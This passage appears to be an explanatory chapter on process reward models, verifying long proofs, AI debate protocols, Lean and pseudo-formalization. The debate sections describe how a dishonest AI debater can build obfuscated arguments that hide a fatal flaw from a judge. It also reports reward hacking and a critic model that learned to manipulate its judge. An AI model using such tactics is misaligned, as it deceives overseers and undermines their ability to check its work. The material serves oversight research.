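The method also cannot correct a mistaken final score. If the model overrates confident but wrong answers, training will make its intermediate scores predict those inflated final scores. Nikulkov acknowledges that the scores only approximate the intended averages, and those averages depend on which continuations the model saw in training.

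### Linking each step to the outcome

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) train a scorer to produce the conditional probabilities that the product rule requires, a method they call Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM).

They define a wrong state as one from which the trajectory can no longer reach the right answer. At each step t, the scorer estimates h(t), the probability that the trajectory enters a wrong state at that step, given that it has not done so before. The probability that it has avoided a wrong state through step t is

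S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

For a solution with T steps, S(T) is the probability that it ends in the right answer. The probability that step t is the first to go wrong is h(t) × S(t − 1), and the reward for the step is

r(t) = log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t))

Here are the values for the wrong price solution, if the scorer assigns it the same invented probabilities as before:

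| Step | h(t) | S(t) | Chance that it is the first to go wrong | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The price rises to 120 dollars | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 2. An equal cut undoes the rise | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.29 | −0.36 |
| 3. So the price returns to 100 dollars | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| 4. Check: 100 × (1 + 0.20 − 0.20) = 100 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The rewards add up to log S(T), which is about −0.48 here, and step 2 accounts for three quarters of it. No reward can be positive, so a policy cannot raise its total by adding steps.

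Training uses three penalties, or losses:

- For a solution with the right answer, the loss is −log S(T), which pushes every h(t) down.
- For a solution with a wrong answer, the loss is −log(1 − S(T)), which pushes S(T) down but does not specify where the solution went wrong.
- For a wrong solution whose first wrong state is at step z, an additional loss is −log(h(z) × S(z − 1)), which pushes h up at step z and down at the steps before it.

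The third loss penalizes the scorer for placing the error at the wrong step. Suppose the price solution goes wrong at step 2, but the scorer swaps the values of h for steps 2 and 4, so that step 4 gets 0.30. S(T) is still 0.62, so the second loss stays at 0.97, but the third rises from 1.22 to 3.02.

Math-Shepherd's rollout labels determine which state counts as the first wrong one. If a step passes whenever at least one completion from it succeeds, the first wrong state in the price solution is step 4, because two of the eight completions from step 3 still reached 96 dollars. This fits the definition of a wrong state as a point of no return, but it would train the scorer to mark the useless check as the error instead of the false claim about equal cuts.

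To test best-of-N selection, Zhang, Shan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write solutions to the 500 problems in MATH500 and had scorers based on Qwen2.5-3B choose among them. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right when there were 32 solutions per problem.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45.2% |
| CRM trained without the location of the first wrong state | 41.6% |
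| Outcome reward model | 51.8% |
| Ordinary PRM | 55.2% |
| CRM | 56.6% |
| Always picking a right answer if there is one | 84.6% |

CRM's lead over the ordinary PRM is seven problems, and with only eight solutions per problem, the ordinary PRM did better, 54.2% to 53.0%. The researchers also aggregated the step scores differently, rating each PRM solution by its lowest-scoring step and each CRM solution by S(T). CRM's lead was larger in guided search, where it reached 64.1% on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter scorer and 100 samples per problem, compared with 61.1% for the best competing scorer.

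The row without step locations is more surprising. CRM's main idea is the link to the outcome, but a scorer trained only on the two outcome losses did worse than a majority vote. Accuracy rose to 50.6% with step locations for 10% of the data and to 57.2% with locations for half of it. Most of CRM's advantage therefore seems to depend on step labels, although it needs fewer of them than an ordinary PRM does.

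### Training a policy on S

The strongest results come from reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested it on six sets of math problems. PURE is Cheng and colleagues' method, which credits steps by the minimum. The second column of averages leaves out AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy | Average without AIME 2024 |
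|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| PURE, without known answers | 42.2% | 45.4% |
| Known answers only | 43.7% | 46.4% |
| CRM, without known answers | 48.5% | 49.6% |
| CRM and known answers | 49.7% | 52.9% |

Training with CRM and no known answers did better than training on known answers alone. Some of that lead is probably luck, since CRM alone solved 13 problems on AIME 2024, while CRM with known answers solved 10. The lead remains when that test is excluded. When the policy was trained with the ordinary PRM, its reward rose while its text grew more repetitive and its accuracy fell. The researchers saw no such collapse with CRM.

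They derive the CRM reward from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential, and cite the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee does not cover their main experiment, because without known answers there is no true reward for the shaping to supplement, and because the final potential, log S(T), differs from one solution to another.

The policy therefore learns to maximise the scorer's estimate of S(T). If the scorer gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.6, training favours the wrong one, and the mathematics doesn't limit how much harm such errors can do.

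Adding known answers reduces the problem but does not restore the guarantee, because the total still includes log S(T). Suppose a right answer earns 1 point. A wrong solution with an S(T) of 0.9 scores log 0.9, or about −0.11. A right solution with an S(T) of 0.3 still scores lower, at log 0.3 + 1, or about −0.20.

The stable runs show that this policy did not exploit a serious flaw in this scorer during the reported training. Writing a harmless opening sentence and then stopping would be an obvious exploit to check for, since such a sentence receives almost no penalty under log(1 − h). To prevent this, the scorer must give a high h to solutions that stop without an answer, which it can learn to do only if its training data contain enough of them.

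Using 1 − h(t) as the reward instead of its logarithm made the policy's solutions much shorter and lowered its accuracy on MATH500 from 77.8% to 71.4%. Taking logarithms of an ordinary PRM's scores also gave 71.4%, so the logarithm helps only when the scores are the conditional probabilities it was designed for.

### Judging a step in hindsight

CRM learns from outcomes, but it still scores each step by reading only the text up to that point. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) let the scorer read the rest of the solution too. They argue that models often explore an idea that looks mistaken and then turn it into a correct solution. A scorer that stops reading at the step that looks mistaken will mark it as the first error.

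Their Global Perspective Process Reward Model, or GPRM, reads four things: the question, the earlier steps with the verdicts it has already given them, the current step, and all later steps. It then writes an answer to each of four questions:

- Is the step consistent with the earlier steps?
- Do the later steps make reasonable use of it?
- Is its own logic and calculation correct?
- Does it still serve the original problem?

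The scorer ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect, adds it to the record and moves on to the next step. For step 2 of the wrong price solution, the scorer could find that step 3 relies on the equal cut and that no later step withdraws it. A wrong verdict on an early step risks causing more errors, because it becomes part of the evidence for every later verdict.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that a scorer without access to later steps located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, misplaced it in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. Showing the scorer the later steps cut the share of misplaced errors to 15.7%. The researchers attribute most of this improvement to the scorer no longer mistaking detours for errors.

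A test on ProcessBench suggests that seeing the later steps helps the scorer. The full 4-billion-parameter version of GPRM, before its final stage of training, had an F1 of 72.3. This fell to 61.1 without the earlier verdicts and to 56.3 without the later steps. Removing both gave 57.0, so on this test the earlier verdicts helped only when the scorer could also see the later steps.

The finished models do well for their size, but the comparison with others is less impressive than the paper's summary suggests.

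| Scorer | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-4B | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 |

The paper's headline gains of 7.8 points on PRMBench and 5.4 on ProcessBench match its 14-billion-parameter model's lead over R-PRM, which is not the strongest competitor. On ProcessBench, GPRM-4B only ties with GenPRM-7B, and both GPRM models score more than 12 points below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024. GenPRM-7B also beats both GPRM models when it averages eight critiques per step.

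GPRM leads more clearly on PRMBench, but its training data resembles that test. GPRM trained first on 80,000 solutions into which a large Qwen3 model had inserted errors, and then on difficult examples from PRM800K. PRMBench also uses PRM800K solutions and inserted errors.

### Hindsight for agents and live search

GPRM also transfers to agents to some extent. On Agent Error Bench, a scorer has to find the earliest critical error in a failed run in a simulated household, a simulated shop or a set of general assistant tasks. Without any training on agents, GPRM-14B found that step in 54.0% of runs and GPRM-4B in 47.0%. AgentDebug, a method that runs on GPT-4.1, found it in 45.0%, and GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt in 28.0%. When the scorer also had to name the part of the agent that failed, GPRM-14B's score fell to 39.0%. The researchers did not test whether agents complete more tasks when GPRM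 checks their work.

A scorer that needs later steps is suited to these runs because they had already ended. In the storage example, its score would come after both copies of the plan were gone.

GPRM judges a step using the steps that follow it, so while a solution is still in progress, the policy has to write those later steps first. At each step, the policy writes eight complete solutions that begin with the steps chosen so far. GPRM judges the next step in each solution along with the rest of that solution, and the search keeps a step that GPRM accepts. The policy then writes eight new completions from there.

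Across six mathematics tests, this search raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 55.0%, compared with 48.6% for the same search without reading the later steps and 49.4% for R-PRM. It also used 71.7% more tokens, about 262,000 per problem, and took 42.4% longer. In best-of-8, where the solutions are already complete, reading the later steps used only 15.9% more tokens but improved accuracy by just 2.2 points.

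The live search produces many finished solutions, and a majority vote over all of them might also do well. The paper reports a majority vote over only eight solutions, which scored 48.0%, so it is unclear how much of the 55.0% comes from GPRM's judgements and how much from the extra attempts.

The problem is harder for an agent, because it can't be certain what will follow its actions. A mathematics solution depends only on the text, but what happens after an agent deletes a file or sends an email depends on the computer and on other people. A scorer would have to judge the action using a prediction of its effects or a trial in a copy of the system.

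### Choosing training data with both kinds of score

Process and outcome scores can also be combined to choose which solutions a policy learns from. A program checks each final answer, and a PRM scores the steps. A filter then keeps right answers with good step scores as examples to follow and wrong answers with poor step scores as examples to avoid, and drops solutions where the two disagree. It would drop the solution that reached the right answer of 12 face masks by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day", if the PRM gave that false step a low score.

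If the reward still depends only on the checked answer, the policy cannot increase its reward by adding empty steps that the PRM scores highly. The PRM still has some influence, because if it gives long solutions higher scores, more of them will pass the filter and the policy will learn from them.

The aggregation rule also affects which solutions the filter keeps. A filter that uses the mean might drop the incorrect solution to the price problem from the negative examples because its steps look too good, even though a policy most needs to learn to avoid solutions that look good and fail. A filter that uses the minimum would be more likely to keep that solution.

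A scorer can also be trained on completed solutions. Solutions in PRM800K usually stop at the first error, so to train GPRM, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues had a teacher model write the rest. They kept only continuations that ended in a wrong answer, so none of these completed examples contains a false step followed by a repair or by a lucky right answer. GPRM may therefore learn to treat a correct final answer as evidence that every earlier step was sound.

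### What a right answer leaves out

CRM makes that assumption explicit. Under its definition, a solution with the right answer has never entered a wrong state, so training pushes h down for every step, including the claim about two days in a day. A progress score can also be positive for that claim if the claim brings the right answer closer. GPRM is more likely to catch the error, because people or a teacher model labelled its training steps for correctness. But the claim could still gain credit on the question of whether later steps make good use of it.

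None of these labels concerns harm. An answer that gives working instructions for something dangerous would get a yes on all four of GPRM's questions. If success means that the plan works, the step that contributes most to the danger would get the highest progress score.

Nikulkov's method could do better here because it can learn from preferences between whole responses, and those preferences can account for harm. Its larger versions outperformed ordinary reward models in the safety category of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Nikulkov suggests that a reward model trained for safety should lower its score when unsafe content appears. A drop in the score could then reveal a harmful answer before it is complete, but only for kinds of harm that the people or models comparing the responses had identified.

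## Checking arguments too long to read in full

The scorers described so far read every step of a solution, but people who have to approve a long argument often can't. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, only one of them is flawed, and a judge has time to check 20 at random. The judge has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950 steps. At about 16 minutes per step, the rate for labelling *Hard2Verify*, that would take more than 250 hours.

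If the judge finds nothing wrong, we have hardly more reason to trust the argument than before. Suppose half of all 1,000-step arguments contain one flawed step and the rest contain none. After 20 randomly chosen steps pass the check, the probability that this argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 49.5%. Sampling works much better when flaws are common. If 50 of the 1,000 steps were flawed, 20 random checks would find at least one of them about 65% of the time.

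### Debate before a judge

The judge could do better with help from someone who knows where the flaw is. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to debate each other. One defends an answer, the other attacks it, and the judge's verdict determines their rewards.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it line by line. The critic disputes a single line, which calls a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge only has to check which version is installed and doesn't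 need to understand the rest of the program.

Each exchange narrows the dispute. If the defender splits a 1,000-step argument into ten equal parts and the critic picks one, two more rounds bring them to a single step. A critic who knows where the flaw is will always lead the judge to it, while one who guesses at every split has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

The 2018 proposal *AI safety via debate* showed that a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumed that debaters never have to guess because they have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

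### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates with people as both debaters and judges, about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong, so they probably could not solve the debate problems themselves.

The researchers first found tactics that better rules could address. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading together, like the chatbot's reply about the price of a coat. The new rules let the opponent also dispute whether the claims support the answer. Another tactic was to use a vague term and decide later what it meant. To counter this, the researchers proposed letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that had no record of the later debate.

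They had no remedy for a third tactic, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. *Debate update* includes a recipe from formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle and that has about an even chance of being true, then claims:

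- A is true.
- If A is true, F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false: the claim that A is true if A is false, and otherwise the "if" claim, because F is false. The debater can split both claims similarly, using new uncertain statements, and exactly one of the resulting four will be false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true. An honest opponent who is sure that F is false can say only that each claim is about 99.9% likely to be true. Checking 20 of them at random would find the false one about 2% of the time.

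Prime numbers provide another example. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains one. The opponent knows that the claim about at least one range is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. A widely used form of encryption relies on this being practically impossible for large enough numbers.

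Experts are often in a similar position. A physicist may recognise from experience that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the faulty line in an opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they can prove step by step to a layperson.

The tactic works because an honest argument can look the same to the judge. An honest argument may also be long, and a mistake in any step may ruin it. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound and the other says it contains an error but can't say where. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one. When Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of two honest physics arguments, each already contained about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to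 be at least 99% confident, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

Barnes and Christiano give no success rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors. Their experiments therefore show that people can construct such arguments in ordinary language, but not how often judges fall for them. They concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments short enough that a random search could find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

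### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

In ordinary debate, the honest opponent loses if it cannot find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues shift that burden to the side making the argument. They call this side the prover. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
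2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. A program draws one combination at random using these probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true. The prover gains or loses points depending on the result.
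6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to move 2.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge decides the last claim directly, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The prover's points in each round are

weight × direction × (result − estimator's earlier probability)

The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator gets the same number of points with the opposite sign. At the start, the prover also gets a small bonus if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

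Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and assigns each subclaim a 10% chance of being the single false one. Every draw from this distribution makes the main claim false, which matches the estimator's probability of 0, so the prover gains nothing.

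Choosing a subclaim to pursue doesn't help the prover either. The estimator has given the subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says "too low" and the judge then decides the subclaim, then before weighting, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. To gain on average, the prover would need information about the flaw's location that the estimator lacks.

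The subclaims are not independent, so the estimator has to give probabilities for whole combinations of them. If it treated them as independent, it would put the chance that all ten are true at about 35%. The prover could then gain points by saying that the estimate of 0 for the main claim was too low.

### The theorem and its stability condition

The theorem guarantees an honest prover a minimum average reward on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does, provided that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and split the question in a stable way. For any prover, some estimator also limits the average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover that is right 80% of the time can earn only about 80% of the honest prover's minimum. The theorem is about averages over many debates, so the judge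 can still reach the wrong verdict in a particular one.

A split is stable if small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the main claim. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of coming out wrong, the main claim must come out wrong with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

where ρ is a number fixed in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. When all ten subclaims are necessary, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the main claim wrong every time. That is also the limit set by Adams's bound.

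Without stability, a dishonest estimator can defeat a correct argument. It denies the main claim, then says that one of the ten subclaims must be false and gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaims are all true, so each estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover splits one of them into ten necessary parts, the estimator can divide the 10% among the parts, and its error on each falls to 0.01. The weights in the scoring formula grow by a factor of ρ each round so that exposing a late error makes up for earlier losses. But if ρ is 4, the weight grows fourfold each round while the error shrinks to a tenth, so after a few rounds the honest prover can no longer recover what it lost.

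Setting ρ to 10 would restore the guarantee but make training slow. With three levels of splitting, training would need on the order of 1,000 (10³) debates to get a useful signal, about as many as if a critic chose subclaims at random. With a ρ of 4, it would need on the order of 64 (4³). Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so they are a poor fit for prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

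An unstable split makes the protocol reject good arguments, but it doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the limit on that prover's reward holds whether or not the split is stable.

*Avoiding Obfuscation* describes the estimator's computation as comparable to the prover's, but this depends on splitting each claim into few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's size includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The bound is an upper limit, so a good estimator might be far smaller. The proof also shows only that such an estimator exists. Its construction uses the correct answers, so it can't be run on an unsolved problem.

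The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper relied on a definition of stability that used conditional probabilities and did not support the result. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Debate in training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play prover and estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages, and larger models replaced the human judge. Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero while its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to settle, and the estimator's probabilities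 stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from them, rather than to scale alone. The two explanations are hard to separate with their evidence, because models this small had trouble making relevant subclaims at all. They also kept the debates short and did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment is better evidence that models are hard to train with this protocol than that the protocol rewards dishonesty. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the related theoretical argument that research on supervising stronger AI systems should focus on both what models can learn and which answers a judge could in principle verify.

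Simpler forms of debate have produced better results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained one model to solve competition mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions, with a language model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. With one, accuracy levelled off above that peak. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best accuracy from training on known answers.

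The critic learned to manipulate the judge too, writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of its criticism because accuracy collapsed in early experiments without a limit. The judge saw the whole solution, so the results do not show how debate would work on arguments too long to read in full.

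The judge's ability also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer without an opponent. On code, logic and mathematics, debate helped more than consultancy, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Gemini 3 Flash was above that level when judging debates by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

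### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical arguments can be checked without sampling or a persuasive critic if they are written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Every expression in Lean has exactly one meaning, and every result includes its assumptions and conclusion. The computer tests each inference against fixed rules, even in a proof with 1,000 steps, and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. A debater can't hide an invalid step in a long argument, and one who claims that a range of numbers contains no factor has to prove it.

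Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. The wrong price solution ended with the check 100 × (1 + 0.20 − 0.20) = 100. Lean would accept a proof of that equation because the equation is true, even though it doesn't describe a 20% rise followed by a 20% cut.

Other mismatches are harder to see. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem about the difference between two counts can therefore be true in Lean and false in the sense its author intended. A proof can also introduce new axioms, although Lean will list them on request. Someone who knows the subject still has to compare the formal statement and every definition it uses with the original problem, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

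OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and about a third of the claimed solutions came with code for a computer to check. The three manuscripts withdrawn early all lacked such code. This is consistent with formal checking removing errors, but three cases are very few. If a third of the manuscripts had code and it made no difference to the error rate, there would still be about a 30% chance that all three withdrawn manuscripts lacked it. Withdrawals also reflect only the errors that someone has already found.

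For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, reviewers can focus on whether the formal statement matches the claim. The other manuscripts need a referee who reads the argument itself, and that referee may face the same problem as the judge with 1,000 steps.

Mathematicians can't easily translate everything into Lean. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* notes that existing libraries of formal definitions and theorems cover only part of modern research mathematics. Even with substantial help from AI, experts can take months or years to formalise a research result.

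### Splitting a proof into self-contained parts

Pseudo-formalization, which researchers at Stanford presented in May 2026, borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary language. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with three parts:

- the premises it relies on
- the conclusion it reaches
- the proof of that conclusion from those premises

A module may use the conclusions of other modules, as long as no module ends up depending on its own conclusion. It can also inherit premises from a larger section, so a definition such as "let S be a set of numbers" need not appear in every module.

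The model then compares the new version with the original and corrects any differences it finds. In separate calls, it checks whether each module's proof establishes its conclusion, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. In another call, the model collects the objections, decides which are serious and gives a verdict. The researchers can repeat the whole procedure several times and reject any proof that fails even once.

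In one solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, for example, an early result showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its opposite, −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. In the original solution, the two statements were far enough apart for a reader to miss the change. The module for the lemma put them side by side, and the checker rejected it.

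The researchers compared pseudo-formalization with direct step checking on *Hard2Verify*, the collection of competition solutions with a human verdict on every step. In direct checking, a model receives the whole solution, divided into steps, and marks the incorrect ones. Both methods used GPT-5.4 mini, with eight runs each. Both found around 90% of the incorrect steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

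On this test, pseudo-formalization beat direct checking on both precision and recall for individual steps. For whole proofs, it found more of those that contained an error, but its precision was not consistently better. The paper's summary, which says the method beats direct checking on both measures, is therefore true only for individual steps.

Splitting the proof accounted for only part of the improvement. When the model graded the whole rewritten proof at once, it still did better than when it checked the original directly. Grading each original step in a separate call, with or without the rest of the solution, did worse than the full method. Stating the premises clearly therefore seems to help even when the checker reads everything together.

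Research mathematics was much harder. In 100 papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors even after eight runs. In a single run with GPT-5.5, direct checking found 54% of the 24 known errors in the set of First Proof solutions, and the other method found 66%, or about three more errors, at almost the same precision.

The method has two weaknesses that Lean avoids. First, the rewriting model may change the argument, for example by repairing the flaw it was supposed to expose, much as small models filled gaps in the proofs they were grading. Second, the model that checks each module can raise false objections, and a longer correct proof is more likely to draw at least one, as with the minimum rule for step scores. The final call, which decides whether an objection is serious, has to reject the false objections without dismissing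 real errors.

### When local checks add up

Local checks are enough in Lean because true premises and valid steps can't lead to a false conclusion. If they did, the argument would have a first false line. That line couldn't be a premise, and it couldn't follow validly from the lines before it, because those are all true.

This reasoning works only if the premises are explicit, the inferences are valid and every part is checked. If a proof relies on an unstated premise, a checker can approve every line without testing that premise. A checker can also miss a false premise that is stated if it accepts the premise as background knowledge, as it might with the false claim in Gemini's quantum field theory proof. If the inferences are only likely to hold, the conclusion becomes less certain with each step. If the judge checks only 20 of 1,000 steps, the earliest false line is probably among the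 other 980.

The order of the steps matters too. If two lemmas each assume the other, both can pass a local check even though neither has any support, so pseudo-formalization rules out circular dependencies.

When the checker is fallible, each part must meet a very strict standard. Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary parts, and we add up their individual risks to guarantee at most a 1% chance of error overall. Each part can then have at most a 0.001% chance of being wrong after checking. The language models tested on *Hard2Verify* are far from meeting this standard.

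The same reasoning can apply to an agent's actions if each check includes the right condition. Suppose the storage assistant's rules had also required each action to leave at least one copy of every file in use. If every such file had a copy at the start and every action followed this rule, every such file would still have a copy at the end. A checker with an accurate count of the copies could then have stopped step 4 by looking at that step alone.
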